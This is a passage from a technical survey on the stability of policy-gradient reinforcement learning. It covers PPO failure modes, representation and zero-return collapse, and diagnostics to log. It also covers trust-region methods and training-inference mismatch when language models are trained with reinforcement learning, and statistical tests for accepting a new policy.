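| Ant | 0.49 | 106 | 89 | 94 | 77 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.74 | 265 | 370 | 313 | 413 |
| Hopper | 0.50 | 234 | 207 | 234 | 58 |
| Walker2D | 0.20 | 799 | 643 | 1,246 | 196 |

The penalty cut the spread by 75% on Hopper and Walker2D and by 27% on Ant, while returns stayed similar. On HalfCheetah it increased the spread by 56%. Jabs and colleagues read this as support for their hypothesis, because HalfCheetah has the highest correlation. But plain PPO's spread was larger on HalfCheetah than on Ant or Hopper, where the correlation was weaker. Four tasks are also too few to establish a pattern.

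It is also unclear why the penalty works. In the printed formula it depends on the state but not on the action, so it acts as a baseline and cannot change the expected gradient of the unclipped surrogate. If the code matches the formula, the effect must come from clipping, advantage normalisation or a change in the noise. For now, one could try the penalty on a task where the spread is a known problem and measure the spread before and after adding it.

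### When a network stops distinguishing states

A fragile policy can fail after one update and recover after the next. In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) describe a slower failure from which PPO does not recover. They trained PPO on six Atari games and four simulated robots, with five runs per setting, and monitored the activations of the policy network's last hidden layer, which are the network's representation of a state. The representation's rank is the number of independent directions that account for 99% of the variation in a batch. A network with a very low-rank representation can barely distinguish between states.

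The rank eventually declined in five of the six games and in seven of eight robot settings (four robots, each with two types of network). The return also collapsed in three games and on three robots. The inputs to the last hidden layer's activation functions grew steadily beforehand. More passes over each batch brought the collapse sooner, but it happened at every number of passes tested when training ran long enough.

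Clipping failed when it was most needed. When two states share a parameter, as X and Y did in the earlier example, samples from one can push the probability ratio in the other past its limit. When only one neuron in the last layer is still active, all states share parameters in this way. If the neuron's outputs for two states have opposite signs, making an action more likely in one state makes it less likely in the other.

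Moalla and colleagues observed the same thing in training. While the representation was rich, its rank had no visible relation to the ratios. Around the collapse, the ratios below the clipping range averaged far less than its lower limit. On Atari, this happened when the rank was in single digits.

After the collapse, several common signals look healthy. In the fully collapsed runs, every neuron in the last layer was inactive, so the network gave the same action probabilities in every state. Those probabilities were nearly uniform, so the entropy (the randomness of the action choice) was high. The ratios returned to their range because the policy had almost stopped changing. In the Atari game Phoenix, the critic's rank was still high when the policy failed.

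Moalla and colleagues tested whether a network could still learn by training copies of it to reproduce the outputs of a randomly initialised network and measuring the remaining error. This error rose sharply around the collapse, which helps explain why further PPO updates could not repair the policy.

Their best remedy, Proximal Feature Optimization, penalises changes in the hidden layer's inputs during an update. With this penalty, no run collapsed on the Atari games Phoenix and NameThisGame. Sharing hidden layers between the policy and critic also helped in these games, where rewards are frequent, but ruined the policy in Gravitar, where rewards are rare. Hiding 90% of the rewards in Phoenix made sharing harmful there too. Resetting the Adam optimiser's running averages for each batch improved the rank but did not prevent collapse. The networks were small, had no normalisation layers and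 used a constant learning rate, so the frequency of collapse may differ in other setups.

### When informative outcomes disappear from the data

A policy can also become stuck while its network is still able to learn. Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026), in *Zero Collapse*, train a program to bid in five successive auctions against an opponent that always bids 5. The highest bidder wins and pays its own bid, and the program receives the value of its wins at the end of the episode. A program that always bids less than 5 wins nothing and pays nothing, so its return is exactly zero.

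The best bid is just above 5, so a correct gradient pulls the policy towards the edge of the losing region. With REINFORCE and no baseline, episodes with zero return contribute nothing to the gradient, so if an update overshoots the edge, the policy can recover only if a sampled bid happens to win. The chance of this depends heavily on the size of the overshoot, as the following figures show for 250 bids per update and a standard deviation of 0.5, the value at the start of training.

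| Average bid | Chance that one bid exceeds 5 | Winning bids per update |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.3% | about 6 |
| 3 | 0.003% | one in about 130 updates |
| 2.5 | 0.00003% | one in about 14,000 updates |

In the experiments, the average bid started at 10, safely in the winning region. Each setting had three runs. REINFORCE with a fixed learning rate never sustained a high return at any of the three rates. An actor-critic method improved substantially in all three runs at one learning rate, but its return then fell to almost zero for the rest of training. At a rate ten times lower, no run collapsed within 500 updates, but the policies had learned little.

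Limiting the length of each parameter step kept REINFORCE's return high in every run, at every limit tested. Replacing the network's output function, which can become completely flat, with a smooth one also kept the return high in every run at the learning rate chosen for comparison. The actor-critic method still collapsed in some runs. With both changes, it collapsed in two of three runs at a medium step limit and in all three at the largest.

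Wrong value estimates explain at least one of these failures. Kumar and colleagues examined the critic shortly before a collapse, in a state with two auctions left. A losing bid was worth about 10 and a winning bid just above 5 was worth about 15, but the critic's estimates implied values of about 0 and −5. The critic had learned the immediate cost of winning but not the later reward, so it ranked the losing bid higher. Shorter steps would still have moved the policy toward the losing bid, but more slowly.

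This result comes from one checkpoint of one run, in a toy market with very small networks, and Kumar and colleagues did not test PPO or TRPO. The mechanism should still apply wherever bad actions all receive the same reward and good ones lie just across a threshold.

### Long steps and policy churn

The clearest evidence on step length comes from *Where Did My Optimum Go?* (Henderson, Romoff and Pineau, 2018), which tested ten optimisers with PPO and an actor-critic method on simulated robots, with ten runs per setting. Adam and similar optimisers, which adapt the step size for each parameter, gave the best results at a small, well-tuned learning rate, but they worked only in a narrow range and diverged as the rate approached 0.01. Plain gradient ascent with momentum tolerated a wider range. When the momentum setting rose from 0.9 towards 1, training diverged in nearly all cases. If the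 gradient keeps pointing the same way, momentum eventually makes each step 10 times as long at a setting of 0.9 and 100 times as long at 0.99.

*Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2016) reports that REINFORCE sometimes changed the action distribution greatly even at a small learning rate, while TRPO and a related natural-gradient method learned more stably.

But a policy can change a lot without failing. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) measured how often the preferred action changes in two value-based programs, DoubleDQN and R2D2, on 15 Atari games. A single gradient update changed it in about 9% of states for DoubleDQN and 6% for R2D2. More than 50 practitioners had guessed how many updates it would take to change the preferred action in 10% of states, and their median guess was 1,000. In Pong, each update still changed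 the preferred action in about 5% of states after the score had stopped improving.

Churn persisted when Schaul and colleagues fixed the data and the learning targets. It dropped sharply only when they trained just a linear layer instead of the deep network, so they consider noisy updates to deep networks the most likely cause. Churn was also useful because the constant changes made the programs try different actions. In many games, the programs learned well without deliberately taking random actions.

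These percentages do not apply to policy-gradient methods, because a tiny change in the estimates can switch the action a greedy policy picks but hardly affects a softmax policy's probabilities.

### Telling the causes apart

A checkpoint saved just before performance fell lets researchers test one cause at a time. The checks below come from several of these studies and from the theory, but none of the studies applied all of them to the same failing run.

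- Step length: repeat the update in the same direction with a tenth of the length. If the return no longer falls, the original step was too long.
- Noise: split a batch in two and compare the two gradients. If they disagree but gradients from much larger batches agree, more data per update should help.
- Value estimates: run the policy from several saved states and compare the actual returns with the critic's predictions. A constant error does little harm, while a wrong ranking of actions reverses the update.
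- Ability to learn: train a copy of the network on random targets and compare it with a fresh network.
- Missing data: count the episodes in each batch that contain an informative reward. If there are none, but the network still learns from a batch that an earlier policy collected, the network is intact and the data are the problem.

A failure may start from one cause and persist because of another. In the auction, a long step or a wrong value can push the bids below 5, where they stay because no bids win. By then it is too late to shorten the steps, and returning to an earlier checkpoint is more promising.

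### What to log

Most of these signals take little computation to record. The clip fraction is the share of samples whose probability ratio lies outside the clipping range. The worst return takes the most computation because it requires evaluating many trial updates. A 95% chance of seeing a failure requires 29 trial updates if failures follow one update in ten, and 299 if they follow one in a hundred.

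| Signal | Warning pattern | Likely cause | Remedy with some evidence | How it can look normal during a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence per update | Spikes, or a steady rise | Steps too long | Lower learning rate (Henderson and colleagues); TRPO's line search | The average hides large changes in rare states, and a stuck policy hardly changes |
| Clip fraction and extreme ratios | Ratios far outside the range | Steps too long, or states that share too few features | Feature penalty (Moalla and colleagues); Simple Policy Optimization in deep networks | Ratios return to the range after a collapse |
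| Entropy, and differences in action probabilities between states | Early fall in entropy, or identical probabilities in all states | Too little exploration, or an inactive network | Temporary bonus for randomness, on a small grid (Ahmed and colleagues); feature penalty for an inactive network | Entropy is high when an inactive network chooses almost at random |
| Gradient norm (length of the gradient) | Near zero while the return is low | No informative outcomes in the data | Limited step length and smooth outputs, as prevention for REINFORCE (Kumar and colleagues) | A critic's errors can keep the norm above zero, and the norm says nothing about direction |
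| Value error against actual returns | Large error, or actions in the wrong order | Misleading advantages | Full returns with a learned baseline instead of a critic that learns from its own estimates, in the auction task | Error on the training targets can be low while the values are 50% off |
| Rank of the policy's representation | Fall towards single digits on Atari | Loss of the ability to learn | Feature penalty; layers shared with the critic if rewards are frequent | The critic's rank can stay high |
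| Worst return over repeated evaluations and trial updates | Some very low returns despite a good average | Fragile policy | Rejecting updates that worsen the lower tail (Rahn and colleagues), though this increased the spread on HalfCheetah | The average return can stay high, and a few evaluations can miss rare failures |

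## Stability when language models are trained by reinforcement learning

The policies in the last section mostly controlled simulated robots or played simple games. A language model is a policy with billions of parameters that writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It chooses each token from a vocabulary of often more than 100,000, and may do so up to thousands of times in one response. Developers first train the model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to make good responses, such as correct solutions to maths problems, more likely. Small policy changes can add up over a long response. The software also introduces error because the program that generates the text and the program that trains the model compute slightly different probabilities.

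### A response as a series of decisions

The state is the prompt and the text generated so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. The reward usually comes after the last token. For a maths problem, a checker might give 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Developers usually don't discount this reward, so the return $J$ is the share of correct responses.

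The value of a half-written solution is the probability that the policy will finish it correctly. If this probability is 40% and a token that begins a wrong factorisation lowers it to 10%, the advantage of that token is −0.3. With rewards between 0 and 1, every advantage is between −1 and 1.

Estimating these values with a critic requires a second network, often as large as the policy. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) avoids this by comparing several responses to the same prompt. Melo, Abate and Gal (2025), in *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*, describe it as widely used for language models. One update has four steps:

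1. Generate a group of responses to each prompt and score them.
2. Subtract the group's average reward from each reward and divide by the group's standard deviation.
3. Use the result as the advantage of every token in that response.
4. Update the policy with PPO's clipped objective, sometimes with a penalty on the KL divergence from the initial model.

If two of eight responses are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Every token in a correct response gets an advantage of +1.73, and every token in a wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, the prompt contributes nothing.

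GRPO reinforces useless steps in correct solutions and penalises sound steps in wrong ones. Only an average over many responses can separate good tokens from bad ones, so gradients from small batches are very noisy.

### How a small change spreads through a text

Each token becomes part of the state for all later tokens. If an update makes the model more likely to begin a proof by contradiction, the model will also have to continue such proofs more often. The old policy's responses may contain little evidence of how well it does that.

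Suppose the old and new policies differ by a total variation distance of 0.007 at every token, and we generate a response from each with the same random numbers. After 100 tokens, the two responses are still identical about half the time. After 1,000 tokens, they are identical less than once in a thousand attempts.

For a response of $T$ tokens with a reward between 0 and 1, the resulting bound is

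$$J(\pi')\ \ge\ L_\pi(\pi')-2T(T-1)\,\mathrm{TV}_{\max}^2,$$

where $\mathrm{TV}_{\max}$ is the largest distance between the two policies' next-token distributions in any context. The penalty grows with the square of the length for the same reason that the discounted penalty grows with the square of the effective horizon: an error requires two disagreements, and a response of $T$ tokens has $T(T-1)/2$ pairs of positions for them.

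The surrogate gain is at most $T\,\mathrm{TV}_{\max}$, which grows only linearly with the response length $T$. For a 1,000-token response, the bound therefore can't guarantee any improvement once $\mathrm{TV}_{\max}$ exceeds 0.0005.

### A guarantee for 4,096 tokens

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derive tighter bounds and apply them to responses of 4,096 tokens. They assume that the KL divergence between the two policies is at most 0.0001 in every context. By Pinsker's inequality, the penalty above is then at most $T(T-1)\,\mathrm{KL}_{\max}$, or

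$$4{,}096\times4{,}095\times0.0001\approx1{,}677.$$

The main improvement comes from the chain rule for KL divergence, by which the divergence between two distributions over whole responses is the sum of the expected token divergences. For 4,096 tokens with a divergence of at most 0.0001 each, the sum is at most $4{,}096\times0.0001=0.41$. Pinsker's inequality then limits the total variation distance between whole responses to 0.45. Adding up the token distances instead would give a limit of 29, which is uninformative because total variation distance cannot exceed 1. With the chain rule, the limit on the shift in contexts grows with the square root of the length $T$, and the penalty grows with $T^{3/2}$.

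| Known about the two policies | Penalty formula | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Largest token KL is 0.0001 | $T(T-1)\,\mathrm{KL}_{\max}$ | 1,677 |
| The same, using the chain rule | $\tfrac43T^{3/2}\,\mathrm{KL}_{\max}$ | 35.0 |
| Also: KL between whole responses is 0.01 | $2T\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}_{\max}\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{response}}}$ | 8.2 |
| Also: largest token TV is 0.005, and TV between whole responses is 0.05 | $4T\,\mathrm{TV}_{\max}\,\mathrm{TV}_{\text{response}}$ | 4.1 |

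Li and colleagues call the result the first non-vacuous guarantee of monotonic improvement for long responses. It reduces the penalty 409-fold in this example, to 4.1, but the guarantee is still vacuous here because the surrogate would have to predict a gain of more than 4.1 in a success rate that can't exceed 1.

The two smallest penalties also depend on assumptions beyond the limit on token KL. A KL divergence of 0.01 between whole responses means that the average token divergence is about 40 times smaller than the maximum. Without such assumptions, the best penalty is 35.0, and it falls below 1 only if the largest token KL is below about 0.000003. A penalty just under 1 is still too large for most updates. To guarantee an improvement when the surrogate predicts a gain of 0.01, the limit on token KL would have to be 100 times lower still.

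A simpler argument gives a much more useful limit on how far an update can lower the return. If the reward lies between 0 and 1, the return can't change by more than the total variation distance between the old and new policies' distributions over whole responses. In the last row of the table, this distance is 0.05, so the update can lower the success rate by at most five percentage points. This argument doesn't use a surrogate, but it can't show that the update improves the return.

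### Why the average divergence is not enough

As in other tasks, one can estimate the average divergence from sampled data, but not the maximum. Li and colleagues prove that a bound on the average, however small, does not bound the maximum. In their example, two policies differ only in one context, which the old policy reaches with probability $p$. The token KL in that context is 1, but the total KL between responses is $p$, which can be arbitrarily small.

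However, the average is still informative about damage in this example. Because the policies agree everywhere else, the new policy also reaches this context with probability $p$, so the return can change by at most $p$. The maximum matters when a bad choice in a rare context would do serious harm, or when we need a proof of improvement.

Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derive a bound without the maximum. For rewards between 0 and 1, its penalty is four times the expected sum of the token TV distances over a response. They call the bound tighter for long responses, and its penalty can be much smaller than the length-squared one. But the surrogate gain can't exceed that expected sum, which is a quarter of the penalty, so this version of the bound can never guarantee an improvement.

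### Training-inference mismatch

Reinforcement learning for language models usually uses two programs. An inference engine such as vLLM generates the responses quickly, and a training framework such as PyTorch FSDP recomputes their probabilities and calculates the gradient. Training-inference mismatch is the difference between the probabilities that the two programs compute for the same response with the same parameters.

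Rounding is one reason the training program and the inference engine compute different probabilities for the same token. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 twice gives 1,000, because each sum is rounded down, but adding the two 4s first and then adding 1,000 gives 1,010. The two programs group their additions differently, and the inference engine may also store numbers with fewer digits to save memory. The differences are tiny for most tokens, but if one leads to a different token being chosen, it changes the context for every token after it.

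Mixture-of-experts models can turn tiny rounding errors into large differences in token probabilities. These models contain many subnetworks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. If two experts have nearly equal scores, a rounding error can change which one the model uses. Li and colleagues give an example in which a token's probability is 0.9 in one program and 0.001 in the other. They report a probability ratio of about 900, but by their definition the ratio is 900 only if the inference engine computed the lower probability, and they say it computed the higher one.

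PPO's clipping doesn't remove a ratio of 900 when the advantage is negative, because it is designed to keep the gradient for a bad action that has become more likely. If the ratio comes from a rounding error, this rule multiplies the token's gradient by 900 for no good reason.

Policy lag occurs when the trainer makes several updates on one batch, or when generation and training run at the same time, so that the responses come from older parameters. It would exist even if the generation and training programs did identical arithmetic. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *EPRO*, distinguish lag from mismatch, whereas Li and colleagues count lag as a source of mismatch.

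### Dropping whole responses

Li and colleagues' Trust Region Masking compares the next-token distributions of the inference engine and the current training policy at every position in a response. If the KL divergence exceeds a threshold at any token, the method drops the whole response from the gradient. It still divides the gradient sum by the original number of responses, so dropping responses makes the update smaller.

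Dropping only the token responsible would prevent an exploding gradient, but the two policies would still differ in that context. The later tokens also follow a context that the training policy might rarely have produced, and the response's reward depends on all of those later tokens. Li and colleagues therefore regard the whole response as unreliable.

Dropping the response doesn't change the two policies either, as the paper acknowledges in a remark. If the KL limit holds in every reachable context, no responses are dropped, and if it fails in any of them, the bound doesn't apply. Masking therefore doesn't create the guarantee, but it can show that the condition has failed and remove some of the most damaging samples. The paper recommends checking that at least 70% of responses are kept, but even one rejected response shows that the condition has failed.

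They also derive a bound that doesn't require this condition. It subtracts several terms from the guaranteed gain, including the share of responses that are rejected. If 30% are rejected, that term alone is 0.3, far more than a single update is likely to gain.

In experiments on Qwen3-8B-Base, an eight-billion-parameter model, clipping individual tokens made training less stable. Masking kept training stable with a limit of either 0.05 on the maximum KL or 0.001 on the average KL. Looser limits of 0.1 on the maximum and 0.002 on the average did not keep it stable separately, but did when combined. The maximum KL limit of 0.05 is 500 times the value in the paper's worked example, so these results support masking as a practical filter, not as an application of the theorem.

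The filter is more likely to reject long responses because they have more tokens that can break the limit. If each token breaks it independently with probability 0.0001, the method rejects 5% of 500-token responses and 34% of 4,096-token ones, which could discourage long reasoning. The exact calculation also requires the full next-token distribution at every position. With 100,000 possible tokens and two bytes per number, the distributions for one 4,096-token response take up about 0.8 gigabytes.

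### Clipping by ratio or by moved probability

Qi and colleagues argue that PPO clips the wrong tokens when it trains a language model. Their example uses the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2.

| Old probability | New probability | Ratio | Probability moved | Inside the clipping range? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.0099 | No |
| 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.19 | Yes |

If the rare token has a positive advantage, clipping removes its gradient even though the model still chooses it only 1% of the time. The common token's probability can keep falling, even after the update has moved 19 times as much probability. The probability ratio of one sampled token is a very noisy estimate of how far the whole distribution has moved.

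Their method, Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), replaces the ratio test with a limit on the estimated divergence. Like PPO, it removes a token's gradient only if the update would move the token's probability further in the direction it has already moved. The estimate that takes the least computation is the change in the sampled token's own probability, but this can miss changes in other tokens. For example, if the sampled token stays at 0.5 while a second falls from 0.4 to zero and a third rises by 0.4, the estimate is zero but the TV distance is 0.4. In their tests, a version that tracks the 20 most likely tokens performed about as well as the one that uses only the sampled token.

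To test stability, Qi and colleagues trained a small model on 1,460 maths problems that it could already solve some of the time, so a stable method should approach 100% accuracy. DPPO came close. Methods with no limit on policy change collapsed as the mismatch grew, despite very low learning rates. A PPO variant also collapsed. It measured policy change from probabilities recomputed by the training program instead of the inference engine's, and DPPO collapsed too when the researchers made the same substitution.

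They then looked for the smallest intervention that would stabilise an unlimited method, and found that it was enough to block updates that penalised a token whose probability had already fallen by at least 0.5. These updates made up at most 0.5% of the total. With a threshold of 0.8 instead, training still collapsed. This is good evidence about the cause in this setup, because removing these updates removed the failure. The length-squared bound adds little to that evidence, since it guarantees nothing even for changes a thousand times smaller.

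In five larger comparisons, all with Qwen models of 8 or 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned faster than GRPO and trained stably, while the other methods often became unstable or collapsed. The evaluations used competition maths problems from AIME 2024 and 2025. One comparison used routing replay, which makes the training program use the same experts as the inference engine. DPPO without routing replay did better than the other methods with it, and adding routing replay improved DPPO further. In separate tests on open-ended requests, DPPO also raised the score from a learned reward model faster than GRPO.

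### Collapse at high learning rates

Melo and colleagues deliberately chose less conservative settings than a standard GRPO setup, with a learning rate five times as high and batches of 96 responses instead of 1,152. They used each batch for one update. Over five random seeds, GRPO, REINFORCE and another GRPO variant all collapsed, with accuracy falling well below the model's accuracy before training.

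Policy lag can't explain these failures, because each batch came from the current parameters. Melo and colleagues also tested clipping with data reused two or five times. The standard clipping range of 0.2 did not prevent collapse. A narrower range helped but reduced accuracy, especially with more reuse.

Their remedy, Curvature-Aware Policy Optimization (CAPO), uses only the model's last layer to estimate, before the real update, how much each token's gradient step would change the objective and the policy's KL divergence. It drops tokens for which either estimate is too large. In its original form, CAPO dropped at most about 8% of tokens, added 3% to the training time and did not collapse. It reached the same accuracy as cautious GRPO with one-thirtieth of the responses on the training benchmark and one-ninth on a set of eight tests.

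CAPO has a monotonic improvement theorem, but the experiments don't meet its conditions. The theorem requires each accepted part of the batch to have a predicted gain above a positive threshold. The code instead accepts any token whose predicted effect is close enough to zero, including tokens whose predicted gain is slightly negative. The thresholds also differed by factors of up to 200 between versions of the method, so a new setup would probably need its own tuning.

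### A record of 74 runs

*Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes records of the team's runs of PPO and its variants on maths problems. The team counted a run as a failure if its policy's entropy fell below 0.35 times its starting value or rose above 1.8 times. The table covers the 74 runs that lasted at least 60 steps.

| Updates per batch | Responses per batch | Runs | Failures |
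|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more | All sizes | 29 | 23 |
| One | Below 1,024 | 20 | 8 |
| One | 1,024 | 25 | 0 |

No configuration with several updates per batch was reliable. Of the 15 runs with eight updates on 256 responses, 12 failed. With one update per batch, every ratio is still 1 when the program computes the gradient, so clipping does nothing and cannot explain why those runs were stable. Li, Li and colleagues attribute the stability to small steps averaged over many responses.

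The record is useful because it includes failures that papers normally leave out, but it is not a controlled experiment. The runs differed in starting model, response length, clipping range and reward. The researchers also changed their method over time, so most of the successful large-batch runs used a better reward. All eight single-update failures combined a smaller batch with a reward that the researchers later abandoned.

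Splitting a batch into more updates also makes each update noisier, because it averages over fewer responses. Splitting 256 responses into eight updates leaves 32 for each, whereas one update on 1,024 responses uses 32 times as many. We therefore can't tell from the record how much of the improvement came from less policy lag and how much from less noise. However, runs with several updates failed from three different starting models, and all eight that used the final method's clipping range failed, which narrows the possible explanations.

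Zero failures in 25 runs is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 11%, even if the runs were independent. Several runs met the entropy criterion for stability even though their accuracy peaked and then declined.

These results limit Qi and colleagues' claim that stable training requires a trust region even at very low learning rates. The 25 large-batch runs had no active limit on policy change and remained stable, some for more than 300 steps. Longer runs might still have failed, because the mismatch in Qi and colleagues' experiments built up gradually. The log in *Unlocking the Critic* would not have shown such a mismatch, because a ratio of exactly 1 implies that the software compared the training policy with itself, not with the inference engine that generated the text.

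The failures in Melo and colleagues' study fit the same pattern. Training collapsed with 96 responses and a high learning rate, even with only one update per batch, but not in the standard setup with 1,152 responses.

### Predicting the policy that generates the text

After an update, the training program knows its own new probabilities but not those that the inference engine would compute with the new parameters. Finding out would mean loading them into the engine and running it again. Wang, Yang and colleagues estimate the missing probabilities by assuming that an update changes both policies in the same way:

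$$\hat\mu'(a|s)\ \propto\ \mu(a|s)\,\frac{\pi'(a|s)}{\pi(a|s)}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the inference engine's policy before the update, $\pi$ and $\pi'$ are the training program's policies before and after the update, and $\hat\mu'$ is the prediction of the engine's policy after the update. Suppose there are two tokens, and the first has probability 0.6 in the engine and 0.5 in the training program. If an update raises the training program's probability to 0.7, the predicted probability in the engine is 0.78.

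The predicted gradient is exact before the first update and becomes less accurate as the parameters move away from their starting values. Wang, Yang and colleagues prove that the step should shrink by an amount proportional to the error in the predicted gradient divided by that gradient's length. Papini and colleagues' rule for noisy gradients has the same form, with sampling error in place of prediction error.

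The true error is unknown during training, so the EPRO method uses the spread of the changes in log-probability across all tokens to flag predictions that may be inaccurate. This spread identified inaccurate predictions better than the sampled token's ratio did. Where the spread is large, EPRO weakens updates that would move a token's probability further from its old value.

In tests on four Qwen models with low-precision inference, EPRO had a higher average accuracy across seven maths benchmarks than the other methods tested. Low-precision inference increases the mismatch between the inference and training programs, so EPRO's advantage may be smaller when both use similar arithmetic.

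### What each remedy controls

Importance correction multiplies each token's gradient by the ratio of the token's probability under the training policy to its probability under the inference engine. These per-token ratios do not correct for differences in how often the two produce the preceding context. The product of the ratios over the whole response does, but it is especially unstable when the response is long. For example, a ratio of 1.001 at each of 4,096 tokens gives a product of about 60. Some methods instead use the geometric mean of the ratios, 1.001 in this example, which is much more stable but no longer gives an exact correction.

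Truncating large ratios reduces the variance, but it made training less stable in experiments by Qi and colleagues. They suspect that truncation removes too much of the learning signal from rare tokens.

The evidence on KL penalties is mixed. Melo and colleagues found that only a strong penalty, with a coefficient of 1, helped prevent collapse, but it also reduced accuracy. In *Target Policy Optimization*, Kaddour (2026) trained a small transformer to produce seven-token sequences, rewarding it only for a perfect result. Removing GRPO's KL penalty raised the average error over 20 seeds from 14.5% to 66.6%. However, this task is very different from generating a long response with a large model.

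| Remedy | What it controls | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One update per large batch | Policy lag and gradient noise | More generated text per update |
| Importance correction by token | Differences in token probabilities | Noisy, and ignores the shift in contexts |
| Ratios for whole responses | Differences in tokens and contexts | The exact product can explode, and the geometric mean is only approximate |
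| DPPO | Tokens whose probability has moved a lot | The simple estimate misses changes among other tokens |
| Trust Region Masking | Responses with a large mismatch or lag | Rejects more long responses, and the exact version needs a lot of memory |
| CAPO | Tokens with a large predicted effect on the policy or objective | Thresholds need tuning |
| KL penalty | Drift from a reference policy | Can reduce accuracy, and usually needs another copy of the model |
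| Matched arithmetic or routing replay | Mismatch at its source | Slower generation or extra data to store, and no effect on policy lag |

To choose among these, one can measure the KL divergence between the inference engine and the training program before the first update on a batch. If both have the same parameters, any divergence is mismatch, which fewer updates per batch won't remove. If the divergence starts small but grows with each update on the same batch, policy lag is the more likely problem, and fewer updates or fresher data should help.

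## Testing a new policy before it replaces the old one

The remedies described above limit how much an update can change the policy, but they rarely prove that a particular update helped. A practitioner who does not trust the update rule can treat the new policy as a candidate and keep the old one unless a test supports the change. The test works with any training method because it uses only data about the two policies.

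### Fresh trials of both policies

If running the candidate is safe and affordable, the two policies can be compared directly.

1. Freeze both policies, and choose the error rate $\delta$ and the number of episodes $n$ before seeing any results.
2. Run each policy for $n$ episodes under the conditions it will face in use. Alternate between them, so that gradual changes such as a warming motor affect both.
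3. Subtract the old policy's average return from the candidate's and compute a lower confidence bound on the true difference.
4. Switch to the candidate only if this bound is above zero.

Hoeffding's inequality gives the simplest bound. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and the candidate is no better than the old policy. The chance that its average return is still higher by $t$ or more is at most $e^{-nt^2}$. For an observed advantage of 0.02, this probability falls to 5% at

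$$n=\frac{\ln 20}{0.02^2}\approx7{,}490.$$

The test therefore needs about 7,490 episodes of each policy to show with 95% confidence that the candidate is better by any amount, and four times as many if the observed advantage is half as large.

Even that many episodes may be too few, because a candidate whose true advantage is 0.02 will show a smaller advantage about half the time and fail the test. The test needs about 30,000 episodes of each policy for Hoeffding's inequality to guarantee such a candidate a 95% chance of passing.

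### Pairing and variance

A paired trial runs both policies from the same starting state with the same random numbers, so that luck affects both alike. Suppose the old policy succeeds in 90% of episodes and the candidate in 92%, and that in paired trials the candidate alone succeeds in 3% of pairs and the old policy alone in 1%. The table shows how many episodes each policy then needs for an observed advantage of 0.02.

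| Bound | Independent trials | Paired trials |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 7,490 | 14,980 |
| Variance-based | 4,580 | 2,100 |
| t-test (approximate) | 1,110 | 270 |

Pairing doubles the requirement under Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the fact that each paired difference lies between −1 and 1. The variance-based bound also uses the fact that most differences are zero. It subtracts

$$\sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{7b\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}$$

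from the average difference, where $V$ is the sample variance and $b$ the width of the range, here 2.

The t-test needs the fewest episodes because it assumes that the average difference is normally distributed. With 270 pairs, this assumption is poor because the two policies' results would differ in only about eleven pairs, with the candidate succeeding in about eight of them and the old policy in about three. If the policies were equally good, a split at least this favorable to the candidate would be as likely as getting at least eight heads in eleven tosses of a fair coin, which happens 11% of the time. The evidence is therefore weaker than the nominal 5% suggests.

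### Testing many candidates

If a practitioner tests 20 candidates independently, each at an error rate of 5%, and none is better than the old policy, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 64%. Dividing the error rate by 20 keeps that chance below 5%. Hoeffding's inequality then requires 14,980 episodes per policy instead of 7,490. The increase is modest because the requirement grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

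Another option is to choose a candidate using one set of data and test it on another. The two sets must be separate, because the candidate with the best score often got it by luck. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same bias in safety tests, where picking the most aggressive candidate that still looks safe favours candidates whose risk was underestimated.

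### When the candidate cannot be run

Sometimes even a trial of the candidate is too dangerous or expensive. Importance sampling estimates its return from the old policy's episodes, multiplying each episode's return by the weight

$$w=\prod_t\frac{\pi'(a_t|s_t)}{\pi(a_t|s_t)}.$$

Episodes that are more likely under the candidate $\pi'$ than under the old policy $\pi$ get more weight. The average is an unbiased estimate of $J(\pi')$ if the old policy has a nonzero chance of taking every action that the candidate might take. The log must include the old policy's action probabilities or enough information to recompute them.

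The weights become extreme over long episodes. Suppose the old policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, while the candidate chooses them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. Each step multiplies the weight by 1.2 or 0.8. The average weight is always 1, but the distribution of weights changes greatly with episode length. The last column, 10,000 divided by the average squared weight, is a common measure of how many equally weighted episodes the data are worth.

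| Steps | Typical weight | Largest possible weight | Effective episodes out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.82 | 6.2 | 6,760 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 83 million | 198 |
| 1,000 | 0.000000001 | $10^{79}$ | Fewer than 1 |

At 1,000 steps, the average depends on episodes so rare that no realistic dataset contains them. The estimate will almost always be close to zero, however good the new policy is.

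### High-confidence policy improvement

*High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) uses importance sampling to compute a lower confidence bound on a policy's return. The method first scales returns to be non-negative, then caps the largest weighted returns to reduce the influence of a few huge weights. Because the returns are non-negative, capping can only lower the estimate, so the bound remains valid.

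Their second 2015 paper, *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, uses the bound to decide whether to change the policy. The user sets a minimum return, usually the old policy's return, and an error rate $\delta$.

1. Put a fifth of the episodes in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Use the training set to find the candidate with the highest predicted return among those likely to pass the test.
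3. Compute the lower bound on that candidate's return from the test set, once.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is at least the minimum. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found" and keep the old policy.

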